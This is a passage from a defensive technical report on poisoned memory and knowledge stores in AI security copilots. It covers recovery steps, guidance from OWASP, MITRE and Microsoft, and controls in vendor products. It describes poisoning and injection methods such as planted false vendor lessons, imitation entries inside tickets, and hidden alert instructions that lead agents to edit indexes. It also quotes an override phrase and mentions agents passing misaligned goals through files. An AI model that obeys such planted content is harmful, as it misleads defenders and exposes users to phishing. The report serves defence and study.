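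Other agents may hold copies of the entry under their own IDs. The retrieval log shows which agents read it, and the SOC can send each of them a withdrawal notice. Lin and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, which automates part of this by withdrawing a skill from search when someone deletes a record the skill cites. Shared files are harder to cover. In another experiment in the same survey, some agents passed misaligned goals to later agents through files when researchers had switched off their memory. A text search for hrtools-courses.com across files, tickets and prompts would catch exact copies, but would miss a note saying that "the vendor's new domain" is safe.

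Vector databases often mark an entry as deleted without removing its embedding from the search index. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that an attacker can recover text from such embeddings until the operator rebuilds the index. This matters more for secrets and personal data than for a false lesson, because searches should no longer return the deleted entry.

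A poisoned entry is hardest to undo once it has affected model weights. Liu and colleagues also describe systems that compress retrieved knowledge into an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Deleting the source entry doesn't change the adapter. The same problem arises if a company trains a triage model on closed alerts, because the 40 wrong verdicts become training examples. The lineage graph should therefore include training runs. The dependable remedy is to retrain from a version that predates the bad data, leaving that data out, which is possible only if the company kept that version and a list of the training examples.

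### Re-examining past verdicts

The SOC has to treat the 40 closed alerts as open cases, because someone may have entered a password on the fake page.

1. Block the domain, then search mail and web logs for employees who received the emails, followed a link or submitted a form. Reset those employees' passwords and end their active sessions before doing anything else.
2. Triage the 19 suppressed alerts, which nobody has examined.
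3. Run the copilot again on the other 21 without the affected entries, using evidence saved at the time. The fake page may be offline by now or show something harmless.
4. Have an analyst decide every case in which the verdict changes, and check a sample of the rest.
5. Correct the recorded verdicts and reasons. A copilot that reads the reasons for recent closures, as Elastic's does, would otherwise keep learning from the old ones.

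An analyst could review 40 alerts individually, but if thousands were affected, the SOC would need to sample them and should start with the accounts that have the most access. It can re-examine an alert only while it still has the evidence. If it deletes raw logs after 30 days and finds the poisoned lesson after 60, it may have to assume that the older emails were malicious and reset passwords.

RAGOrigin's two-second figure covers only the search for the responsible entry. Lin and colleagues propose separately reporting how accurately, how completely and how quickly a system restores its memory. A SOC can get its own figures by running an exercise. It plants a lesson about an invented vendor in a test copy of the copilot, lets the lesson feed summaries and a rule, and gives the response team one wrong verdict. It then times how long the team takes to reopen the last affected alert. The organisers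 know everything that was affected, so they can also count what the team missed. If the team finds 38 of 45 affected items, the other seven show which links nobody recorded.

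## What security guidance asks for

A SOC that has chosen its controls can compare them with published guidance to see what it has missed. All the documents discussed here are voluntary or come from a vendor, but a contract or a regulator may require a company to follow one.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, the non-profit behind Agent Memory Guard, publishes two lists of ten major risks, one for language models as components of an application and one for agents, which use tools and carry memory between sessions.

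In the 2025 edition of the first list, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends four groups of controls:

- fine-grained permissions on the store, with strict partitions between groups of users
- validation of incoming data, acceptance only from trusted and verified sources, and regular audits of the store for poisoning
- review of data combined from several sources, with tags that classify it
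- detailed, immutable logs of retrieval

The last item covers reads but not writes. If the SOC had followed it exactly, the SOC could have found out which alerts retrieved the false lesson about hrtools-courses.com, but not who added the lesson.

OWASP (2026) replaced this edition in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vector entry fell from eighth to ninth place and its scope did not change. A vote by practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases determine the rest. Those databases record software flaws, such as the ones in Milvus, but probably few cases in which someone quietly poisoned a company's store, so the lower rank is weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

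The agentic list, which OWASP (2025) published in December with input from more than 100 experts, goes further on writes. Its sixth entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the entry's nine recommendations, which include scanning every new memory before saving it, recording its source, keeping snapshots for rollback, and expiring memories that nobody has verified. OWASP also advises against automatically feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory. It recommends requiring two factors before an agent can use a high-impact memory, such as a provenance score and a tag showing that a person has checked it.

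Velida goes through the nine recommendations for a personal fitness app, and the results show how much the wording leaves to the developer. The app does not yet use trust scores, but the post suggests code for them. A new message starts with a score of 1, which falls with age:

trust after *d* days = *e*^(−0.01*d*).

The agent ignores a message once its score drops below 0.5, unless a person has verified it. An unverified false message would therefore stay in use for about 69 days (ln 2 / 0.01), while a verified message would never expire, even after the vendor's domain changed owners.

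The suggested two-factor check requires a score of at least 0.7 and either human verification or an age under 24 hours. An entry that an attacker planted an hour ago passes both parts without anyone looking at it. In phishing triage, where the attacker can send the email straight after planting the entry, the 24-hour exception would defeat the purpose of the check.

### MITRE ATLAS

The research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Companies use it to describe threats and plan tests, not to certify compliance.

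MITRE's entries match several of the attacks in earlier sections. *RAG Poisoning* describes placing manipulated documents where a RAG system will index them. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers changes to what an agent reads, and *Memory* covers changes that persist into later sessions.

MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes a less obvious attack, in which one document contains text that imitates another. For example, a criminal could send the SOC a ticket containing what looks like a separate entry, titled "Approved vendor domains", with the SOC manager's name and a recent date. The model may read the ticket as two entries, although the store holds only one. A signature on the ticket would be valid, and a search by author would not find the imitation. An analyst could not delete the imitation separately, because it exists only as part of the ticket.

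The relevant defence in ATLAS is Memory Hardening. Its description, as republished on the website PromptRiskDB, suggests requiring outside authentication and validation for memory updates, checking the meaning of retrieved memories before the agent acts on them, and monitoring memory and repairing it after poisoning. It does not specify who should validate an update or how.

PromptRiskDB links no defence to RAG Poisoning, but its copy of MITRE's data is undated and may not be current. A SOC could still apply the same validation to its document index, since a false vendor domain does as much damage there as in an agent's memory.

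### Government guidance

Governments have published less about knowledge stores in particular. The US standards agency NIST updated its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy gives researchers and companies common terms for attacks, including attacks through retrieved content, and surveys possible mitigations, but it does not set requirements.

In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends tracking where data came from in a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes. It also recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. But the advice on signatures is about data used to train and tune models, so a company could follow it fully and still leave its retrieval store unsigned.

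Other guidance treats stored memory mainly as a privacy risk. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging memory that is no longer needed. Purging also limits how long a false entry can last, but if the SOC purges the history too, it may be unable to trace the damage.

### Microsoft's pattern for agent memory

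Microsoft gives the most detailed advice on writes, in an undated pattern for securing AI agents. It treats memory as both sensitive data and a control plane (something that directs how the system behaves). A stored memory can change which tools an agent chooses or what it refuses to do, long after the conversation that produced it.

Microsoft recommends a gate that every write has to pass:

1. Check that the caller has permission, and give each caller no more permission than it needs.
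2. Confirm that the user intended the write, and avoid implicit or autonomous memory creation from untrusted sources.
3. Apply rules about content. Credentials, payment data and known malicious patterns should never enter memory, and sensitive attributes such as health or religion should enter only if the user stated them explicitly.
4. Label the entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version.

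The genuine hrtools.com lesson would pass the gate because an authorised analyst wrote it on purpose. The false lesson about hrtools-courses.com would also pass if a forged email had deceived the analyst. The gate would be more effective against an instruction hidden in an email, since no user had asked the agent to remember anything.

Two of these rules need adapting for a SOC. Step 2, read strictly, would stop a triage agent from saving almost anything, so its notes should go into quarantine instead. Step 3's ban on known malicious patterns would exclude notes that quote attacks, so the SOC would need a way to store such text as evidence without letting the agent treat it as an instruction.

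Microsoft recommends isolating stored memories by user, agent and tenant through access controls, not through instructions to the model. The system should treat retrieved memories only as candidates and check them for freshness and malicious content before the agent uses them. Users should be able to see when a memory influenced an answer, and to edit or delete that memory.

The pattern also recommends logging the identity, time and source whenever anyone creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory. Microsoft advises tracking where a memory has spread, which requires the same lineage records as finding an affected set.

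History should be sufficient for investigation and rollback, but Microsoft gives no minimum period. In the earlier example, the SOC discovered the false lesson after three weeks, so a two-week history would have been too short. Keeping more history uses more storage and retains more personal data, which Microsoft lists among the pattern's trade-offs.

Microsoft suggests several measures of progress, including the share of memory operations logged with full provenance and the average time to detect and repair poisoning. Both can overstate progress. If the application logs all 1,000 of its own operations while an intruder makes five changes directly in the database, a dashboard that counts only the application's operations shows 100%. The true figure is 1,000 out of 1,005, or 99.5%, and the five missing operations are the ones the SOC most needs to see. The average detection time leaves out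 undetected poisoning.

The pattern describes recommended practice and is not evidence that any particular product works this way. In its example, copilots send audit events to Purview, Microsoft's data governance service. Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring service, checks those events for signs of poisoning. The example does not name the copilots or state that Security Copilot's feedback lessons produce such events.

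### The recommendations side by side

The table compares the two OWASP entries, MITRE's Memory Hardening, and Microsoft's pattern. "Not named" means the recommendations do not mention the control, although a company could adopt it to meet a broader recommendation.

| | OWASP, vector entry | OWASP, ASI06 | MITRE, Memory Hardening | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Vendor advice |
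| Write authorisation | Fine-grained permissions; only trusted, verified sources | Least privilege; authenticated, curated sources | Outside authentication and validation of updates | Authorised caller and confirmed user intent |
| Provenance labels | Tags for classification, not for origin | Source attribution | Not named | Source, identity, time and model version on every entry |
| Signatures | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
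| Append-only or versioned storage | Immutable logs of retrieval only | Snapshots and version control | Not named | Logs of all operations and a retained history, with no requirement that they be append-only |
| Separation of agent writes | Not named | No automatic return of agent output to trusted memory | Limits on the agent's ability to store memories | No autonomous writes from untrusted sources; isolation by agent |
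| Human review | Review of combined data, without naming a reviewer | For high-risk actions; a human-verified tag for high-impact memories | Not named | Users confirm intent and can edit or delete memories |
| Rollback | Not named | Snapshots, rollback and quarantine | Repair of poisoned memory, with no method given | History sufficient for rollback |

The signatures row stands out because signing and hashing are among the few controls whose result a program can check exactly. The joint government guidance recommends signatures, but for a different kind of data.

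None of the four columns includes a check that a stored vector matches its text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that OWASP recommends auditing the store's integrity but does not specify how to bind vectors to text. A SOC could therefore follow the advice by auditing only the text, and miss an altered vector.

### Guidance for security copilots

The main recommendations are meant for any application with a knowledge store, so they don't address problems specific to alert triage, such as an attacker who writes the query. The closest example is in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by a co-lead of OWASP's agentic list. The slides are on NIST's website but are not NIST guidance. In the example, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative, and their automated playbooks shut down services and isolate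 networks.

This is the opposite of the training-vendor case, where a false lesson makes the copilot close a real alert. A SOC that lets agents take action therefore has to consider both errors. If it only made the copilot more suspicious in response to poisoning, an attacker could plant an entry that describes a vital server as compromised, and the SOC's response would cause an outage.

NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, covers defenders' use of AI as one of its three focus areas. But it is organised around the broad outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, so the SOC still has to decide what counts as a protected lesson.

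More specific guidance may follow. In September OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard, and in November it released two more parts of its best practices for data security in generative AI.

### How specific guidance should be

The case for general wording is that the same list has to serve a hospital, a bank and Velida's fitness app. Trust scores matter little in the app, where a single user writes and reads everything.

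Specific rules can also be wrong. OWASP could have told auditors to accept any vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the recomputed one, but in tests by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, that seemingly strict tolerance left more than half of the questions exposed with either embedding model. A rule that named a signature algorithm would need revising if the algorithm became unsafe. Wanger also found that the major vector stores had no built-in provenance checks, so few companies could have met a strict requirement just by changing a setting.

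Almost any store can satisfy advice to validate data and use trusted sources. One company could quarantine every agent-written note while another searches new notes for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", and both could report that they follow ASI06. A customer or auditor reading those reports could not tell which company did which.

A test of the outcome avoids much of this problem, because it specifies what should happen without prescribing the technology. A SOC could turn the general recommendations into tests like these and run them on a copy of its store:

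| Recommendation | Test | The store passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for writes | Use the triage agent's credentials to change an analyst's lesson | The database refuses |
| Log every operation | Make ten changes through the application and ten directly in the database | The log shows all 20, with the right accounts |
| Audit the store's integrity | Swap the vectors of two unrelated lessons | The audit reports both |
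| Keep agent output out of trusted memory | Ask the agent to summarise an email that contains an invented vendor domain | The domain does not appear in trusted memory |
| Support rollback | Delete one lesson, then roll back a change to another | The second lesson returns to its old text and the first stays deleted |

The second test would expose the misleading 100% on the logging dashboard. The third test works whether the SOC signs its vectors, recomputes them or compares their codes, so the guidance could include it without prescribing one of those methods.

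## What commercial security copilots actually provide

Vendors' documentation is the best public evidence of which controls a product has, but most of it is undated and changes without notice. The dates below, all in 2026, therefore show when each page had the content described.

### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft explains on its 15 May page for the Security Alert Triage Agent that this is the same agent as the Phishing Triage Agent, which still had a separate page on 1 May. The agent now also handles some cloud and identity alerts. Existing customers don't have to install anything, and their settings and feedback carry over, so any false lesson in the old agent's memory does too.

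In May the cloud and identity alerts were still in preview, and analysts could teach the agent only about email and collaboration alerts. The hrtools.com lesson would go through these steps:

1. The analyst changes the alert's classification and types a reason. Unless the analyst also selects "Use this feedback to teach the agent", the reason is only an audit record.
2. The analyst selects "Evaluate feedback". The agent drafts a lesson, and the system checks that the feedback is relevant and does not conflict with earlier feedback.
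3. The analyst compares the draft with the intended meaning and saves it to the agent's memory.
4. The feedback page lists the analyst's original words beside the lesson, with both classifications, the analyst's name, the date, and the IDs of the feedback, alert and incident.
5. An administrator can later reject the lesson. The agent then stops using it, but the record stays on the page.

Each item on that page has one of three statuses. "In use" means the lesson is in memory and affects verdicts. "Conflict" means the feedback contradicted earlier feedback on a similar incident. "Not in use" covers rejected lessons and feedback that never entered memory.

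The relevance check requires feedback to concern the email under review, and an analyst can give feedback only once per alert. Neither rule would stop an intruder who controls an analyst's account. The intruder could send the company an email from hrtools-courses.com, have someone report it, and use the resulting alert to teach the agent that the domain belongs to the training vendor.

The conflict check makes it harder to replace a genuine lesson, but it can also delay a correction. Suppose a criminal buys hrtools.com and an analyst tries to teach the agent that mail from the domain is now phishing. If the system reports a conflict with the old lesson, the analyst can reword the feedback or have the old lesson rejected. Rewording can't remove a real contradiction, so the analyst needs an administrator to reject the old lesson, which presumably stays in use until that happens.

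Microsoft does not explain how the system recognises a conflict. A lesson that adds hrtools-courses.com as a second vendor domain doesn't contradict the lesson about hrtools.com, so it might well pass.

### Who can teach the agent and who can reject a lesson

The permissions on the Microsoft page for the phishing agent are as follows.

| Action | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| See the agent's results | Anyone with the five permissions below |
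| Teach the agent | Anyone with the same five permissions |
| Open the feedback page | Anyone with three of the read permissions, or a Security Administrator |
| Reject a lesson | A Security Administrator |
| Set up, pause or remove the agent | A Security Administrator |

The five permissions allow a user to read Security Copilot, basic security data, email metadata and email content, and to manage alerts. None of them is specifically for teaching the agent, so anyone who can see its results can teach it. A SOC that wants only senior analysts to do so has no separate permission to withhold from the others. Microsoft also recommends that the people monitoring the agent have at least the agent's own permissions, which means they can all teach it too.

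The agent's identity has the same five permissions. Microsoft doesn't say whether the agent could use them to teach itself. The agent may have no way to submit the feedback form, but the permissions alone would not prevent it from doing so. A SOC can check the feedback page for entries under the agent's identity. This works better if the agent has its own identity, as Microsoft recommends, than if it runs under an existing user's account.

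Microsoft describes feedback as "explicitly provided and approved", but the documented steps don't include a second approver. The analyst who writes the feedback also evaluates and saves it, and an administrator can reject a lesson only after the agent has started using it. A SOC that wants two people to approve each lesson would have to arrange this outside the product, for instance by requiring a colleague's agreement in the ticket before the analyst saves the lesson.

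Administrators can manage feedback only one item at a time. If an intruder used a hijacked account to teach the agent 30 lessons, an administrator would have to open and reject each one. Removing the agent takes a single action but deletes everyone's feedback. The SOC would keep the history of triaged incidents, including the verdicts, but lose the feedback records that might help explain them, so it should copy the feedback page before removing the agent.

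Microsoft says Purview's audit logs record the agent's decisions, reasoning and actions. Neither product page describes expiry dates for lessons, a way to restore the memory to an earlier state, or signatures on entries.

### Where Microsoft's own pages disagree

A general FAQ on Security Copilot agents (20 June) contradicts the product pages. Microsoft says in the FAQ that an agent does not summarize how it interpreted feedback and that the interface does not show conflicts, but the product pages describe a preview of the lesson and a "Conflict" status.

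The FAQ is probably the older text, even though this copy is more recent, because it describes the agents as a public preview and email triage was generally available by May. The current product therefore likely has the preview and conflict check, but a SOC can check by submitting two contradictory pieces of feedback in a test environment.

The FAQ also says that administrators can view, edit and delete the contents of memory, while the product pages explain only how to reject feedback. Rejecting feedback preserves the original lesson for investigators, but editing might not.

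According to a third page, Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* (14 June), Security Copilot's Owners and Contributors can give agents feedback. The page's instructions for rejecting feedback don't mention the Security Administrator role. These are general rules for the platform, so the stricter rule for the phishing agent may override them. A SOC should test whether a Contributor can reject a phishing lesson through the Security Copilot portal. If so, an intruder with a Contributor's account could remove a genuine warning about a lookalike domain.

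According to Microsoft's FAQ, none of the six agents it covers takes an action that can't be undone, which is somewhat reassuring. An analyst can reopen a closed alert, but only after someone notices the mistake, and by then an employee may have typed a password into the fake page. Microsoft also mentions a red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but gives no results for poisoned memory.

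### Elastic's Knowledge Base

Elastic's older assistant has the clearest documented distinction between personal and shared knowledge. According to Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base* (2 December), an entry can be a single document or a whole search index, and its author marks it private or global. A private entry affects only its author, while a global entry affects everyone in the same space, a separate work area in Elastic's interface. Changing global entries requires an additional privilege, "Allow Changes to Global Entries".

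An author can also mark an entry as required knowledge, which adds it to every message sent to the assistant. Ordinary entries reach the model only when they seem relevant. An intruder with the global privilege could therefore add an entry about hrtools-courses.com to every colleague's conversations by marking it as required, without wording it to match a particular alert.

Users can also create entries in chat by starting a message with "Remember", or with "Always remember" to make the entry required as well. These entries start as private, which limits the damage if text hidden in an alert causes the assistant to save something. Elastic does not say whether the assistant asks for confirmation before saving.

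The global privilege protects much less when the entry is an index, because someone with the privilege adds the index once and the assistant can then access whatever anyone later puts into it. Elastic's connectors can fill an index from GitHub, Jira, Teams, Google Drive, Slack or email, and its crawler can copy websites on a schedule.

In Elastic's example, a crawler collects threat intelligence from a site. One rule blocks every page, and a second allows addresses that contain "threat-intelligence". These rules restrict which pages the crawler copies but don't check what those pages claim. If an attacker takes over the site, the next crawl can add a false report to the index without anyone using the global privilege again.

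### What replaces it

Elastic has deprecated this assistant in favour of Agent Builder, a platform for configuring agents. Agent Builder does not use Knowledge Base entries, and Elastic does not migrate them. A SOC that switches therefore starts without its old lessons, true or false, and has to provide the useful ones again in another form.

Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant* (8 June) says that the old entries remain accessible to anyone who switches back to the older assistant. If the SOC returned to it after a year, perhaps because of a fault in the new one, it could bring back a lesson about hrtools.com that had since become false. Before switching to the new assistant, the SOC should save a copy of the entries for investigations and then delete the originals.

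Elastic (29 April) describes a skill in Agent Builder as a package of instructions, tools and context for one kind of work, such as alert triage. From version 9.4, Elastic Security has a single default agent that customers extend with skills. A custom triage skill that names the training vendor's domain would influence verdicts much as a global entry did.

Elastic's permissions page (early December) lists separate privileges for editing agents, custom tools and skills. A user with only the "Read" privilege can chat with agents and view skills but not change them. Elastic doesn't describe a private version of a skill or a second approval for changes, so anyone with the skill-editing privilege can in effect change shared knowledge.

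The agent may be able to make changes too. Every agent has built-in tools that can call the APIs of Elastic's database and web application with the user's privileges. Elastic warns that some operations run without a confirmation prompt and that agents can approve others automatically. If an administrator asks about an alert that contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them, it could in principle edit an index or a skill. An analyst with read-only access who asked the same question would not expose the store in this way. Administrators can reduce this risk by using a separate account with few privileges when they ask agents about alerts.

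Agent Builder can also collect traces of what its agents do, which might help a SOC reconstruct a verdict. But in a comparison table in June, Elastic rated Agent Builder's audit logging as partial and the older assistant's as full. Anyone with access to the traces can read every user's, so the SOC may want to restrict that access.

Elastic is also experimenting with memory that agents write themselves, though not in its security product. Elastic says Nightshift, part of its IT monitoring software, has a persistent knowledge base that agents read before investigating an incident and write to as they learn.

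### Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks offers a document store called the Knowledge Center for the AI agents in Cortex XSIAM, its security operations platform. The feature was in preview and off by default on 23 October, according to the company's *Manage knowledge sources (preview)*. Customers can upload files of up to 5 MB, such as procedures, policies and analysts' notes, or link to documents in Confluence or Google Drive.

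Its logging is the most detailed of any security product covered here. An audit log records when someone uploads, deletes, enables or disables a source, or connects one to an agent. When an agent uses a source, the log includes the source's name, and the answer can contain a short citation. After discovering a false vendor list, the SOC could therefore search for the investigations that used it.

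The log would be less helpful if the source had changed in the meantime. A linked Confluence page can synchronise automatically once every 24 hours, and Palo Alto Networks does not say whether the Knowledge Center keeps earlier versions. An employee could add hrtools-courses.com to the page just before the daily synchronisation and remove it just afterwards. The agents would have the false version for almost a day, while anyone who opened the Confluence page would see the correct text. Investigators would have to compare the synchronisation time with Confluence's edit history.

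The customer chooses which agents may use a source. The option to share it with all agents includes any created later, so a document meant as background for a reporting agent could also influence a future triage agent. Selecting agents individually is safer.

A customer can also disable a source without deleting it. The source stays in the list with its text, so this is a convenient way to quarantine a suspect document. The documentation does not describe an approval step before a source becomes active or any screening of its content. The "Learning" status means only that the system is still processing the document.

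It is less clear who can add a source. The Knowledge Center page lists "view/edit permissions" as a requirement, but Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant role-based access control* (24 October) states that a role with only View/Edit can see agents and actions and cannot interact with agents. According to the same page, the Agents Admin permission lets a user attach the vendor's built-in knowledge to custom agents and view all uploaded documents. The page doesn't state which permission allows uploads, so a SOC has to test uploading with each role.

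The rules for agents' instructions are clearer. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentic Assistant Agents* (24 October), a user with the Manage Agents permission can edit only their own agents, while an Agents Admin can edit all agents, including built-in ones. Its examples give Manage Agents to security engineers but not to analysts or threat hunters.

Agents on the related Cortex AgentiX platform need a user's explicit approval before taking sensitive actions, and an audit record shows which agent ran each action and which user invoked it. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* (24 October) does not specify whether changing a knowledge source counts as sensitive.

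### Dropzone AI

Dropzone AI's Context Memory stores facts about an organisation and has three main inputs (24 November). When an analyst changes an investigation's conclusion, the agent turns the analyst's notes into memory. Staff can also add facts by hand, and programs can import exports from Confluence, Jira and ServiceNow. According to Dropzone AI's *Roles and Permissions* (24 November), an ordinary member has "minimal write access", which includes creating context memory. None of the three roles is an approver role.

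Dropzone AI advises customers to store only facts about people, systems and applications in this memory. Workflows and if/then rules belong in a separate feature, custom strategies, which only administrators can create or change. This resembles SAFE-Mem's separation of descriptions from rules, but Dropzone AI doesn't describe a check that enforces the advice. Facts are also hard to separate from rules. One of the company's examples of a good fact is that an application "is allowed in our environment", which is a permission. Any member could presumably record in the same form that mail from hrtools-courses.com is allowed.

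According to Dropzone AI's API documentation (23 November), customers can retrieve each entry's text, creation and last update times, expiry date, tags and source type. The source type can be a settings form, a chat message, an edited investigation or an import from another system. A SOC that discovered a problem in Confluence could use this field to review every imported entry. Of these security products, Dropzone AI comes closest to labelling entries by origin.

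However, the data returned to customers does not include the author. A SOC investigating a hijacked account could filter for entries from edited investigations but could not use this interface to find the entries that the account had written. Dropzone AI says it deactivates users instead of deleting them so that audit logs still account for their actions. Those logs may contain the author's name.

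Similarly, the interface returns an expiry date, but the requests for creating and updating an entry have no field to set it. The product may set the date in some other way. A SOC could instead write a short program that runs each night and archives vendor lessons created more than 90 days ago.

A SOC can archive a suspect entry to take it out of active use, then restore it with a separate request if it proves sound. An update is riskier because it replaces the text, and the interface offers no way to retrieve the earlier wording. The SOC could keep both versions by archiving the old entry and creating a new one.

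The interface can also sort entries by how often the product has used them. After a poisoning, this would help a SOC decide which suspect entries to examine first, although the count does not show which investigations were affected.

### Google, Splunk, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Panther

Google's triage agent may have less customer-written knowledge to poison. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* (12 November) does not describe a store where customers can write lessons. The agent it describes searches logs, looks up threat intelligence and reconstructs what ran on a machine. Analysts rate its verdicts with a thumbs up or down, which Google says helps refine its threat classification.

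The agent reads the tags and priority of the case an alert belongs to, so anyone who can edit those fields has some influence over the investigation, even without a knowledge store. Audit logging is optional, and Google's search instructions list only two operations, starting an investigation and retrieving one. To find out who changed a tag, a SOC would need its case system's records.

Customers can also add memory from outside the product. *Integrating Google SecOps into Gemini Enterprise using custom MCP*, a community guide, explains how to connect Google's general-purpose assistant to the security platform. It tells the user to ask the assistant to remember the company's customer ID, region and project ID, so that later questions go to the right place. A false project ID in that memory could send the assistant's searches to the wrong project, where they might fail or find nothing suspicious.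 The SOC could instead store these values in the connector's configuration, where changes are easier to control.

Splunk's triage agent makes recommendations and leaves the decision to the analyst. According to Splunk, it never changes fields for the user, so a poisoned recommendation can't close an alert by itself. It can still persuade an analyst to close one, and Splunk suggests using high-confidence recommendations to close false positives quickly.

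Public descriptions of Charlotte AI, CrowdStrike's assistant, suggest a larger role for stored knowledge. CrowdStrike says that its specialised agents share "one memory of the environment" and that each investigation makes the next more precise. If the agents do share findings this way, a false one could reach all of them, but CrowdStrike doesn't say in its marketing text who or what can write to that memory. Customers can also build CrowdStrike agents from their own playbooks and procedures, and choose which actions need an analyst's approval.

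Part of Charlotte AI's knowledge comes from its vendor, CrowdStrike, which says its own experts validate the data used to train the agents. Customers' permissions don't cover this write path, so they depend on CrowdStrike's internal controls.

According to SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC*, the company has made its agent for investigating alerts available to all its endpoint protection customers. The trade publication MSSP Alert lists role-based activation and adjustable autonomy among the agent's safeguards. These control who can run the agent and how much it can do on its own, which is separate from who can change its knowledge store.

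Panther makes the broadest claim. On its marketing page, it promises human approval for "every write" and a log of every AI action, and says that agents never have more permissions than the user who invoked them. Panther does not say there whether a "write" includes saving knowledge or only changes such as new detection rules. On the same page, it attributes an 85% drop in alerts reaching the queue to outcomes that suppress repeat alerts. If a past verdict can suppress later alerts, closing an alert is a kind of write, and customers should ask whether the approval rule covers it.

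### Microsoft 365 Copilot as a comparison

Microsoft has described more checks on memory for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its general office assistant, than for its phishing agent. In a 22 June post, Microsoft says that classifiers inspect content for prompt injection and remove malicious input before the assistant writes anything to memory. The assistant is also "designed to run" a check called Task Adherence on every explicit memory write, to look for tool calls that do not match what the user wanted.

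Microsoft illustrates the risk with a hypothetical attack. A user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers them, and the assistant updates its memory so that the attacker receives the user's schedule. Task Adherence could catch this write because the user had not asked for it. In the post, Microsoft credits three outside researchers whose reports informed the work, but gives no detection rates.

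The office assistant checks for malicious instructions and unintended writes, while the phishing agent checks for irrelevance and contradiction. A false lesson from a deceived analyst would pass both of the office assistant's checks and Microsoft's recommended gate. Only a contradiction check could catch it, and only if the lesson conflicted with an earlier one.

The office assistant's logs show when a memory changed in a field called MemoryUpdated, which SOC analysts can search for in their usual tools, Defender and Sentinel. A SOC could use it to raise an alert when an assistant's memory changes shortly after the user opens an email from outside the company. Microsoft says its goal is full traceability from the source content to the memory and the answers it influenced. For now, the SOC may learn that a memory changed without being able to tell which document caused it.

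Memories also fall under the same retention and investigation policies as email, and Microsoft's legal search tool can find and remove AI-related data. The post does not specify whether any of these checks apply to the phishing agent's lessons. Customers who use both products should ask Microsoft whether they do, since it evidently has the technology.

### Controls by product

In the table, "documented" means the vendor describes the control, whether or not anyone has tested it. "Partly" means the description is incomplete or covers only some cases. "Not found" means none of the documentation cited above describes the control, though the product may still have it. For Agent Builder, the entries in question are skills.

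Google's triage agent is not included because its documentation does not describe a store that customers can edit. The statements from Splunk, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Panther are too general to grade, and those companies' full manuals may describe further controls.

| Control | Microsoft triage agent | Elastic Knowledge Base | Elastic Agent Builder | Palo Alto Knowledge Center | Dropzone Context Memory | Microsoft 365 Copilot memory |
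|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed to write | Documented | Documented | Documented | Partly | Documented | Partly |
| Extra permission for shared entries | Not found | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Approval by a second person | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Content check before saving | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Documented |
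| Author or source shown on each entry | Documented | Not found | Not found | Documented | Partly | Not found |
| Agent-written text kept apart or labelled | Partly | Partly | Not found | Not found | Partly | Not found |
| Signature on each entry | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Log of changes | Documented | Partly | Partly | Documented | Partly | Documented |
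| Record of which entries an answer used | Partly | Partly | Partly | Documented | Partly | Not found |
| Expiry date | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly | Partly |
| Withdrawal of a single entry | Documented | Not found | Documented | Documented | Documented | Partly |
| Return of the whole store to an earlier state | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
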